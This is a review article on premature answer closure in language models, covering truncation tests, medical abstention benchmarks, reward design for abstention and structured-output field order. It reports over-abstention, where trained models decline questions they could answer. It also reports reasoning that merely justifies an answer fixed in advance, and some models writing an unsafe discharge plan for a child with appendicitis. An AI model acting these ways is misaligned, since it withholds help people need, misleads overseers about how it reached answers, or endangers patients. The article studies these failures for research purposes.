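# Premature answer closure in language models: two-phase decoding, step-level rewards and the evidence that they work

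## What premature closure is and how it is measured

Premature closure occurs when a language model commits to an answer before its reasoning or the available evidence supports it. The model has committed once its answer no longer changes, whether or not it has written the answer down. It can still produce text that looks like reasoning after that point, weighing options and raising doubts, without affecting the result. Researchers have tried to prevent this at inference, for instance by separating drafting from answering, and in training, by rewarding steps that build toward an answer and penalising the model for settling on one too soon. Both approaches require knowing when the model committed, which the finished text does not show.

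A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a decoding rule picks a token, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different responses.

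A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models enclose it between two markers, and the answer starts after the closing marker, called the end-of-thinking token. This order does not show that the reasoning produced the answer. The model may have assigned one answer the highest probability from the beginning, and the probabilities may never have shifted.

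People use the name premature closure for three different failures:

- A model fixes its answer before its reasoning is done, and the rest of the chain defends a choice already made.
- A model answers when the evidence is insufficient, so that no amount of further thought about the question would justify the answer.
- A model fixes the answer's tokens too early in the order of generation. This can happen in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text in a flexible order and can write the answer before the reasoning that should lead to it.

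A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. More thinking time might help a model that stops reasoning too soon, but it cannot supply a fact that the question leaves out. The measurements below cover answers that a model settles on before it finishes reasoning.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and GRPO

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward goes to individual steps of the reasoning, or of an agent's episode (an agent is a model that acts through tools such as a search engine). Process rewards often come from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a program can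 check the answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* that process reward models need labels for single steps, which are expensive and scarce.

A common training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. For each question the model writes a group of responses (64 in that paper), and each response *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage, the number that sets how strongly training pushes its tokens up or down, is

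*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. In GRPO the group's average does that job.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 32 of the 64 responses are right, each right response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it gets about +7.9, and the wrong ones get about −0.13 each. If all 64 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

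With an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If both are correct, a response that opens with a guess and pads it with argument gets as much credit as one that derives the answer. On a hard question where only one of 64 responses is correct, that response receives an advantage of +7.9 however the model reached the answer. An outcome reward therefore does nothing to discourage premature closure, though the formula does not show that training produces it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, which can give different parts of one response different advantages. A process reward model scores every step, the algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for all steps that end at or after that token.

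Papers often report the results of such training as Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses is correct. If each response has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the rest, Pass@1 is 5% and Pass@64 is about 96%. A model that starts with the same wrong guess in every sample gains almost nothing from the extra 63 samples, so Pass@K can reveal a kind of closure that average accuracy does not show.

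### The truncation test

The main way to find the point of commitment goes back to July 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, described a test they called early answering. Nearly all of them worked at the AI company Anthropic. Later researchers vary the details, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Let the model answer a question in full, and keep both its chain of thought and its final answer.
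2. Cut the chain at set points, for example after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length.
3. At each cut, make the model answer at once. In a reasoning model this means adding the end-of-thinking token and the opening characters of an answer.
4. Record the share of these forced answers that match a reference answer, over several samples.
5. Plot that share against the position of the cut.

The resulting curve is the confidence trajectory, where "confidence" means agreement among forced answers, not how sure the text sounds. The model shows premature confidence when the curve is already high near the start of the reasoning.

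In a made-up example, a jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a model has to work out the original price. The correct answer is £100, since 80 / 0.8 = 100. A tempting wrong answer is £96, from adding 20% back onto £80. Without reasoning, the model answers £96 nine times in ten and £100 once. It then writes two chains of thought. In one, it notes that £80 is 80% of the original price, divides by 0.8 and ends on £100. In the other, it adds 20% of £80 to £80 and ends on £96.

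| Chain and reference answer | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends on £100, compared with its own final answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Ends on £96, compared with its own final answer | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Ends on £96, compared with the correct answer | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The chain that ends on £100 has a rising trajectory because the reasoning moved the model off its first guess. The chain that ends on £96 has a high, flat trajectory because the model had guessed £96 before it wrote the first word, and the arithmetic only justified that guess. The £96 chain's curve stays near zero throughout if it is measured against the correct answer instead. The choice of reference answer therefore matters a good deal when comparing curves from different experiments. Gai and colleagues use the model's own final answer when they examine existing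 models and the correct answer in their training runs.

Gai and colleagues sort trajectories automatically by computing Spearman's rank correlation between the share of matching answers and the position of the cut. They class a trajectory as gradual if the correlation is 0.4 or more and as premature if it is lower. In the example, the rising curve scores 1.0 and the high, flat one about 0.3. But rank correlation doesn't take the height of the curve into account. A curve that rose from 0.90 to 1.00 without a dip would also score 1.0 and count as gradual, even though the answer was almost fixed at the start. This is probably not a large problem in their data, because their alternative measure, which weights early confidence directly, agreed with the grouping in more than 87% of cases. They also found more logical flaws in the prematurely confident chains.

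Lanham and colleagues ran the original test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and counted how often the model gave the same answer as with the complete chain. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards. On three science tasks (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. As a cross-check, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order by how much the answer depended on the reasoning.

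A rising trajectory shows that the text of the chain influenced the answer, but not necessarily for the better. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, answers moved more than on any other task except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy by just one percentage point. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%.

### How much reasoning comes after the decision

Datta, Zhao and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models with much longer chains in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (April 2026). They forced an answer after every sentence and found where it last changed. Their main figures are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged over their tasks, its predicted answer changed in only 32% of queries, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

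That average covers very different tasks. On the raw traces, the answer changed at least once in about 81% of mathematics questions with numeric answers, 41% of multiple-choice questions, 46.5% of questions where the model had to write a search query, and 2% of those where it had to pick a tool. These numbers average to more than 32%, whether one weights tasks or questions equally, so the 32% figure seems to come from trajectories that Datta and colleagues had smoothed. They smoothed them because forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, more than three times per chain in the mathematics set, and they wanted to count a new answer only once it had held for several sentences in a row. Still, the claim that models decide early is much weaker for mathematics than for choosing tools.

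Removing all of the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 60 percentage points on the mathematics questions and about 15 on multiple choice. Removing only the end of it did much less harm. A small classifier used the model's internal activations to stop the reasoning once the answer looked stable, which saved around 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

Their results on harder questions are more relevant to closure as a fault. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the forced answer never changed in 39% of cases, while overall accuracy was 5.2%. Even if every correct answer was among those that never changed, the model had a wrong answer before it began reasoning and kept it throughout on at least 34% of the questions. Considering other answers might not have corrected many of these errors, since the model may have lacked the knowledge.

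### Why early commitment is not itself an error

A model can settle an easy question at once. On ARC Easy, the model Lanham and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time without reasoning. That left little for a chain of thought to correct, and reasoning almost never changed the answer. In their tests with sums, where they could set the difficulty, models of the same size settled on an answer earlier when the sums were easier. Larger models also settled earlier. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

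This could mean that models reason less honestly as they grow. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which measured three families of open models, offers a less alarming reading. A larger model may hold in its weights knowledge that a smaller one has to spell out, in which case the chain adds nothing new and the answer stays the same. A flat trajectory alone is not enough to tell which reading is correct.

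In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Besides forcing answers, they trained probes (small classifiers) to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and had another model read the chain and report when the text revealed a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, probes and forced answers identified the final choice long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of all three methods started low and rose gradually, staying closest together in DeepSeek-R1.

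In one of their DeepSeek-R1 cases, the model was asked what the phrase "New World Order" meant. Its probe confidence was above 90% before its first step, and it then went through all four options three times without any shift. This wasted tokens but closed off nothing that mattered. In another case, the model was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. It leaned toward the Python 2 answer and reached about 90% confidence in it, but at step 38 it considered the difference between the versions and changed its answer. High probe confidence partway through therefore doesn't mean the model has committed to an answer, and an early exit at that point would have locked in the mistake.

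The trajectory shows only when the model commits to an answer. Calling that commitment premature also requires some sign that the answer lacked support, such as a wrong answer to a question the model can solve with more work, or an audit showing that the conclusion does not follow from the steps.

### The trap in greedy re-runs

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) shows that, under greedy decoding, stopping a model partway and checking whether it continues to the same answer can't tell us whether it had already committed to that answer. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same prefix always produces the same next token, and a re-run from any point on the model's own greedy path must reproduce the original ending. Agreement would be 100% at every cut, even if the answer had been undecided until the last line.

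The truncation test avoids this because it interrupts the model's reasoning with an end-of-thinking token and the opening of an answer, which the model was not about to write. The forced answer can therefore differ from the eventual one. But the interruption also puts the model in a slightly unnatural position. Boppana and colleagues found that in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 the probes improved as the reasoning went on while forced answers did not, and they suspect the unnatural prompt is the reason. Forced answers can thus miss information that is already present in the model.

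Zhang and colleagues measure the probabilities themselves. For a yes-or-no question they take the text so far, compute the log-probability that the model would now write each answer in a specified wording, and subtract:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a δ of 2 gives "yes" about 88% of their combined probability. The commitment point is the first token, before any visible answer, where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and never changes sign afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens from that point to the visible answer.

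One study tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 352 small problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, using a fixed five-line template that ends in a verdict. The mean lead, or the number of tokens by which the answer was settled before the verdict, ranged from 17 to 31 depending on the condition. In a replication with stricter control of the output format, mean leads fell to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. The main parity template has the model write "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, just before the verdict, so a lead of three or four tokens may be little more than the distance between the two words. The longer leads are harder to explain this way. Some occurred with wrong answers. In a task that compared two sums, the error in eight incorrect responses was settled an average of 19 tokens before the verdict.

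The definition also can't be applied until the response is finished, because δ could still change sides before then. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that could be applied during generation, stopping once δ was large and had kept its sign over three tokens. On the parity problems, it matched the eventual answer only 51 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In the stricter replication, rules they tuned on other responses matched 90 to 100% of the time, but three of the four did not trigger until the response was about two-thirds done or later.

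## Medical questions with no right answer: an error that standard training leaves

The term premature closure comes from research on how doctors make diagnoses. It describes a doctor accepting a first hypothesis and then giving little thought to the alternatives. Medical researchers have long considered it a major contributor to diagnostic error, but they usually inferred it from indirect signs, such as an incomplete list of the patient's problems.

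In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly. They asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates to diagnose 12 written cases. Four of each student's cases opened with a salient distracting finding (a detail that points strongly to a wrong diagnosis), four ended with one, and four had none. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the patient had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, and the expected mistake was to diagnose recurrent cancer. The students read the history, the examination and the laboratory results on separate screens while software recorded their time. They should read the case faster if they closed prematurely, but more slowly if the distraction made them weigh two competing diagnoses.

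| | No distracting finding | Finding at the end | Finding at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (1 = all correct) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Share of diagnoses that followed the distraction | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Reading time, seconds per word | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Only the early finding made the students read significantly faster, by about 11%. This fits premature closure, but the evidence is not very strong. The difference in accuracy between early and late findings was not statistically significant. The instructions also told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, work quickly and remember that "the first impression is often correct", which may have produced some of the effect. Students would also have read faster if they had skimmed the rest of the case for support for their first idea.

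In a commentary, *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) questions whether the students were biased. A distracting finding is still clinical evidence, and a program that applied Bayes' rule to the case would also raise the probability of the wrong diagnosis. The order of the findings would not affect the program's result, but Norman considers the order effect small. He adds that there is little evidence that teaching people to recognise particular biases reduces diagnostic errors. Al Essa and colleagues put more weight on knowledge. In their earlier experiments, doctors who knew which findings separate two similar diseases were not misled. This is a reason for caution about instructing a language model to avoid premature closure, because the instruction adds no medical knowledge either.

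### Exam questions without a correct option

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) applies the clinical term "premature closure" to language models. The three Stanford researchers define it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", meaning that a model answers or gives guidance when it should ask for more information, abstain, refuse or send the patient to urgent care. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.7.

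The multiple-choice part used 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on United States licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. Half of the questions in each set had their correct option removed and were shuffled in with the intact ones. A model could choose an option or abstain. Choosing any option on a question without a correct one counted as a false action. Each model answered under two system prompts. The baseline prompt asked it to respond as a careful clinician and allowed it to abstain. The safety prompt added that it must abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

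The table gives the rate of premature closure (%) under the baseline prompt and then under the safety prompt. The last two columns are for open-ended medical questions.

| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 68 → 47 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 73 → 34 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
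| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 74 → 48 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 82 → 66 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |

On both exams, the safety prompt lowered mean false action, the rate at which models chose an option on questions with no correct one, from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on intact questions, but their mean false action fell less, from about 69% to 52%.

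The study had no human participants, so these rates don't show how a doctor would have done. Exam questions usually ask for the best of the listed options. A model that picks the least bad one is using a sensible exam strategy, even though the prompt let it abstain. Some of the remaining options may also have been defensible second choices.

### Open-ended questions

The open-ended part comes closer to medical practice. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Handler and colleagues used 861 of them: 181 that lacked needed context but seemed low-risk, 180 that lacked context and might be urgent, 250 with enough information for a direct answer, and 250 that called for hedging or a question back to the user. Premature closure averaged 30% under the baseline prompt. No answer to the 250 conversations with enough information could count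 as premature closure, so the average over the other 611 is about 42%.

The largest contrast was between low-risk and urgent underspecified questions. Models closed prematurely on 73 to 96% of the low-risk ones (81% on average) and on 5 to 36% of the urgent ones (19% on average). Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of danger but not to missing context when a case looks harmless. They suggest that signs of urgency may be better represented in training data.

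But the two rates measure different behaviour. A response counted as premature closure if the model answered a low-risk question without seeking clarification, or gave advice on an urgent one without appropriate escalation. A model could therefore pass the urgent questions by sending everyone to hospital, without identifying any missing information. The baseline prompt also included an instruction to give a "clear, direct" response, which discourages asking the user questions. The contrast probably reflects a real weakness, but the different criteria and the prompt wording make its size hard to interpret.

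In one low-risk case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave no context. Under the baseline prompt, Grok 3 listed possible diagnoses in detail and gave interim advice. Under the safety prompt, it briefly mentioned possible causes, recommended an examination and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75. On questions with enough information, models asked for clarification or escalated in 3.5% of cases under either prompt, so the safety prompt did not make them noticeably more evasive.

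The 191 adversarial queries come from HealthBench Professional, a set of harder cases, and physicians wrote them to draw out unsafe answers. The mean rate of premature closure was 78% under the baseline prompt and 65% under the safety prompt. One query described a five-year-old with textbook signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge under both prompts, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 wrote the plan while noting the risk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. This is a serious failure, since the query contained enough information to show that the child should stay in hospital. The four models that complied followed an unsafe instruction rather than answering with too little information, but the study's broad definition counts both as premature closure.

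The ranking of the models also changes between tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of false action on both exams and the lowest rate on the adversarial queries. Handler and colleagues attribute all these results to a general tendency to answer, but the changes in ranking suggest at least two separate weaknesses.

### What the scores can and cannot measure

Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also judged every open-ended response, including their own. The main results use GPT-5.4's labels. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on HealthBench, possibly because its labels favor its own style, although they put Claude Opus 4.7 ahead on the adversarial queries.

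The two judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.685, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that kappa, if each judge flagged 30% of responses, they would disagree on about 13%. The safety prompt's gains on HealthBench were only 4 to 8 points, so judging errors make their size uncertain, although many of these errors may cancel out because the same judge marked both conditions. The exam results do not have this problem because a program can check whether the model chose an option.

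False action records only that the model gave an answer, whereas a confidence trajectory shows when the answer formed. A model that settled on option B before its first word gets the same score as one that considered all four options at length and then chose B. The study therefore can't show whether more reasoning would have helped, and some wrong answers persist after extended thinking. Developers can also train agents to gather evidence before they answer, but evidence can't add the correct option to a question that lacks it. The model should abstain on these questions, but ordinary training gives it little reason to do so.

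### Why a guess scores better than an abstention

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, describe the incentive to guess in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being correct, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero.

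Suppose two models take a four-option exam with 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and can only guess at the other 40. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at random and scores about 70, so it ranks higher despite giving about 30 wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining.

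Outcome rewards in training usually follow the same rule, so GRPO reinforces lucky guesses and discourages saying "I don't know" as much as giving a wrong answer.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 32.5% of the test questions before training and never abstained afterwards. Its correct answers rose from 23% to 37%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had rarely abstained before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55% to 44%. So right-or-wrong training can improve a model's knowledge and still remove its ability to abstain. The false actions in the Stanford study fit this pattern, but Handler and colleagues did not examine how developers had trained the five models, so it is an inference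 that this kind of training caused them.

As an alternative, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for an answer with probability *p* of being correct is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the stated threshold.

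| Threshold *t* | Loss for an error | Score if 95% sure | Score if 70% sure | Score if 25% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |

Kalai and colleagues give a loss of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but this must be a slip, since their formula gives 3. In the exam above, with a threshold of 0.5, the cautious model would still score 60 points and the guessing model would fall to about 40. The safety prompt in the Stanford study called for high confidence but specified no numerical threshold and no penalty for errors.

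### Training with a penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues wanted to change the tests and did not train a model on this rule. Several groups have since trained models on it, mostly using small models and questions that have a correct answer the model may not know. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about questions whose correct option is missing.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), by Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, is the closest study in subject. The researchers trained two models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer scored 1, an error scored −1, and the reward for "I don't know" varied. When that reward is 0, answering has the higher expected score if the model's chance of being right is above 50%. When it is 0.3, the threshold rises to 65%. Gao and colleagues trained their two models on NaturalQuestions and tested them on BioASQ,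 a set of biomedical questions. The table gives both groups' results in per cent.

| Model and test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | None | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| | Penalty, 50% threshold | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| | Penalty, 65% threshold | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA | None | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| | Penalty, 50% threshold | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
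| | Penalty, 65% threshold | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | None | 55.8 | 43.9 | 0.3 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| | Penalty, 50% threshold | 39.0 | 4.0 | 57.0 |
| | KARL | 57.7 | 9.5 | 32.8 |

At the 65% threshold, Qwen-3-4B gave about 17 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If the penalty for an error is one point, the model's total score doesn't change. If the penalty is 1.86 points, as the 65% threshold implies, the score nearly doubles, from about 15 to 29 per 100 questions. Jha and colleagues tested on only around 100 questions, so all the MedMCQA figures are rough. Still, Granite-3.3-2B clearly declined to answer too often, since a model that applied the threshold properly would have kept answering the questions on which its confidence was high.

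Gao and colleagues trace this over-abstention to the way GRPO compares responses. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions earn the higher reward, so training makes abstaining more likely, and this can spread to questions the model could have learned to answer. Once the model abstains on everything, all responses earn the same reward and learning stops.

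KARL rewards abstention only when none of the sampled responses to a question is correct, and punishes it otherwise. Training starts with a phase that mixes in ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain. On BioASQ, KARL produced far fewer errors than right-or-wrong training, but its rate of correct answers was about 8 points lower. The rule may suit open questions better than multiple-choice exams. If a model guesses at random among four options, eight samples will include the correct one about 90% of the time, and KARL would then punish abstention on a question the model knows nothing about.

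Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme collapse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 when rewards from the hard questions no longer influenced training, which shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. A standard term that pulls a model back toward its original behaviour did not help, because its effect fades along with the reward signal as abstention becomes near-certain. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter version collapsed in the same way and recovered only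 after more than 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues recommend that models always answer during training and report how confident they are, with separate rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence. The developer then applies the threshold only when the model is in use. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test whether the model could state it in words.

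Penalties can also have no effect. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model with the wording of Kalai and colleagues and a new random threshold for each question. The model's rates of refusal and error barely changed with the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If six of eight responses are correct and two are wrong, each wrong response gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the loss per error is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. The size of the loss matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and such groups are rare.

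Without the division, the advantages in this example are −1.5 and −7.5, and the model can learn the difference. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that high thresholds would not dominate training. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which Qwen3-4B-Base abstained rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training, so it lost little knowledge. But 81% is short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the accuracy of its answers missed the target by an average of 38 points, barely better than the 39 points after ordinary training.

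Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, also dropped the division and still found an abrupt switch. They trained a small model, initially about 70% accurate, on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it for saying "I don't know" and giving it a larger reward for correct answers. No run ended in general abstention when 0.70 times the reward for a correct answer exceeded the reward for abstaining. When the reward for correct answers was too small, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems. Whether the model kept answering thus depended largely on its average success rate, whereas the threshold arithmetic implies that it should decide each question separately.

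A separate model can instead decide whether to show an answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning with penalties, using Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, though each training run used only 504 questions. They then trained a selector to predict whether an answer was correct, and showed only answers that scored above a threshold. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, this system answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%. A simpler filter, based on the original model's own estimate that its answer was correct, answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23%. On another test, NQ-Open, the selector still scored worse than a system that never answered.

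*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer from retrieved documents and their own knowledge, did include questions on which the model should abstain. Fine-tuning for abstention raised one 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%. However, the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The original model had correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned model declined, so fine-tuning made the model decline many questions it could have answered.

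## Reasoning first, output format second: two-phase structured decoding

The software around a model can also make it answer too early. Programs that use a model's output usually need it in a fixed format, such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, but the output does not always match it. Constrained decoding enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it.

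The developer supplies a grammar or a schema that defines the permitted outputs. Before each token, the decoder works out which tokens could come next under those rules, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

*p*′(*t*) = *m*ₜ *p*(*t*) / Σᵤ *m*ᵤ *p*(*u*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, and *m*ₜ is 1 if the rules permit the token and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The mask checks only the form of the output, so it permits a wrong number if the format is valid.

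### Why the order of the fields matters

Suppose a schema has a text field for the reasoning and a number field for the answer. A model that writes from left to right can base each field only on what comes before it, so if the answer field comes first, the model has to fill it before writing any reasoning.

For the jacket that costs £80 after a 20% discount, an unconstrained model might start with "First" with a probability of 0.90, "96" with 0.09 and "100" with 0.01 (treating each number as one token). When the schema puts a numbers-only answer field first, the mask removes "First". After rescaling, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.10. The model then fills the reasoning field with an argument for whichever number it wrote. The truncation test at the 0% cut also forces an answer before any reasoning, but here the user receives that answer. If the reasoning field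 comes first, the mask allows "First", and the model can divide by 0.8 before it answers.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. The model had to join the last letters of several words and answer in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not a particular order of fields. Every response put "answer" before "reason". On the same task, GPT-4o mini scored 86% with a newer setting that enforces the developer's schema, compared with 76% in JSON mode and 83% in free text, although scores varied by several points between prompts.

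*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why an answer-only format limits a model. If the grammar permits only a fixed, finite set of answers, the model gets a bounded number of steps however long the question is. Under standard assumptions, it can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another is widely believed to be outside that class. If the grammar also has room for reasoning before the answer, a suitably built model can carry out any computation step by step, using one token per step. The proof covers only finite sets of answers, and it shows that such a model exists, but not that a trained model will use the extra room well.

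### The dispute over format restrictions

Tam and colleagues claimed more broadly that format restrictions damage reasoning, and that stricter ones generally do more damage. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they compared a plain request for JSON with one that also specified the fields. Specifying the fields lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy from 87% to 23% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

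Syntax errors probably caused some of the drop in accuracy. The parser failed on 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses to GSM8K, which could explain most of that model's drop. It failed on only 0.13% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so that model's drop must have another cause.

In November 2024, .txt, which sells structured generation software, published a rebuttal by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt called the paper's claims "very serious accusations" and disputed its evaluations. According to a second reply, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the company had traced the Llama-3-8B results mostly to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model as a parser. As its title suggests, the second reply did not entirely dismiss the original concern.

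In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) later found more faults in the prompts. Two versions of a task about shuffled objects had instructions to choose from "four" options but listed seven. The worked examples for that task came from an unrelated task about stereotypes.

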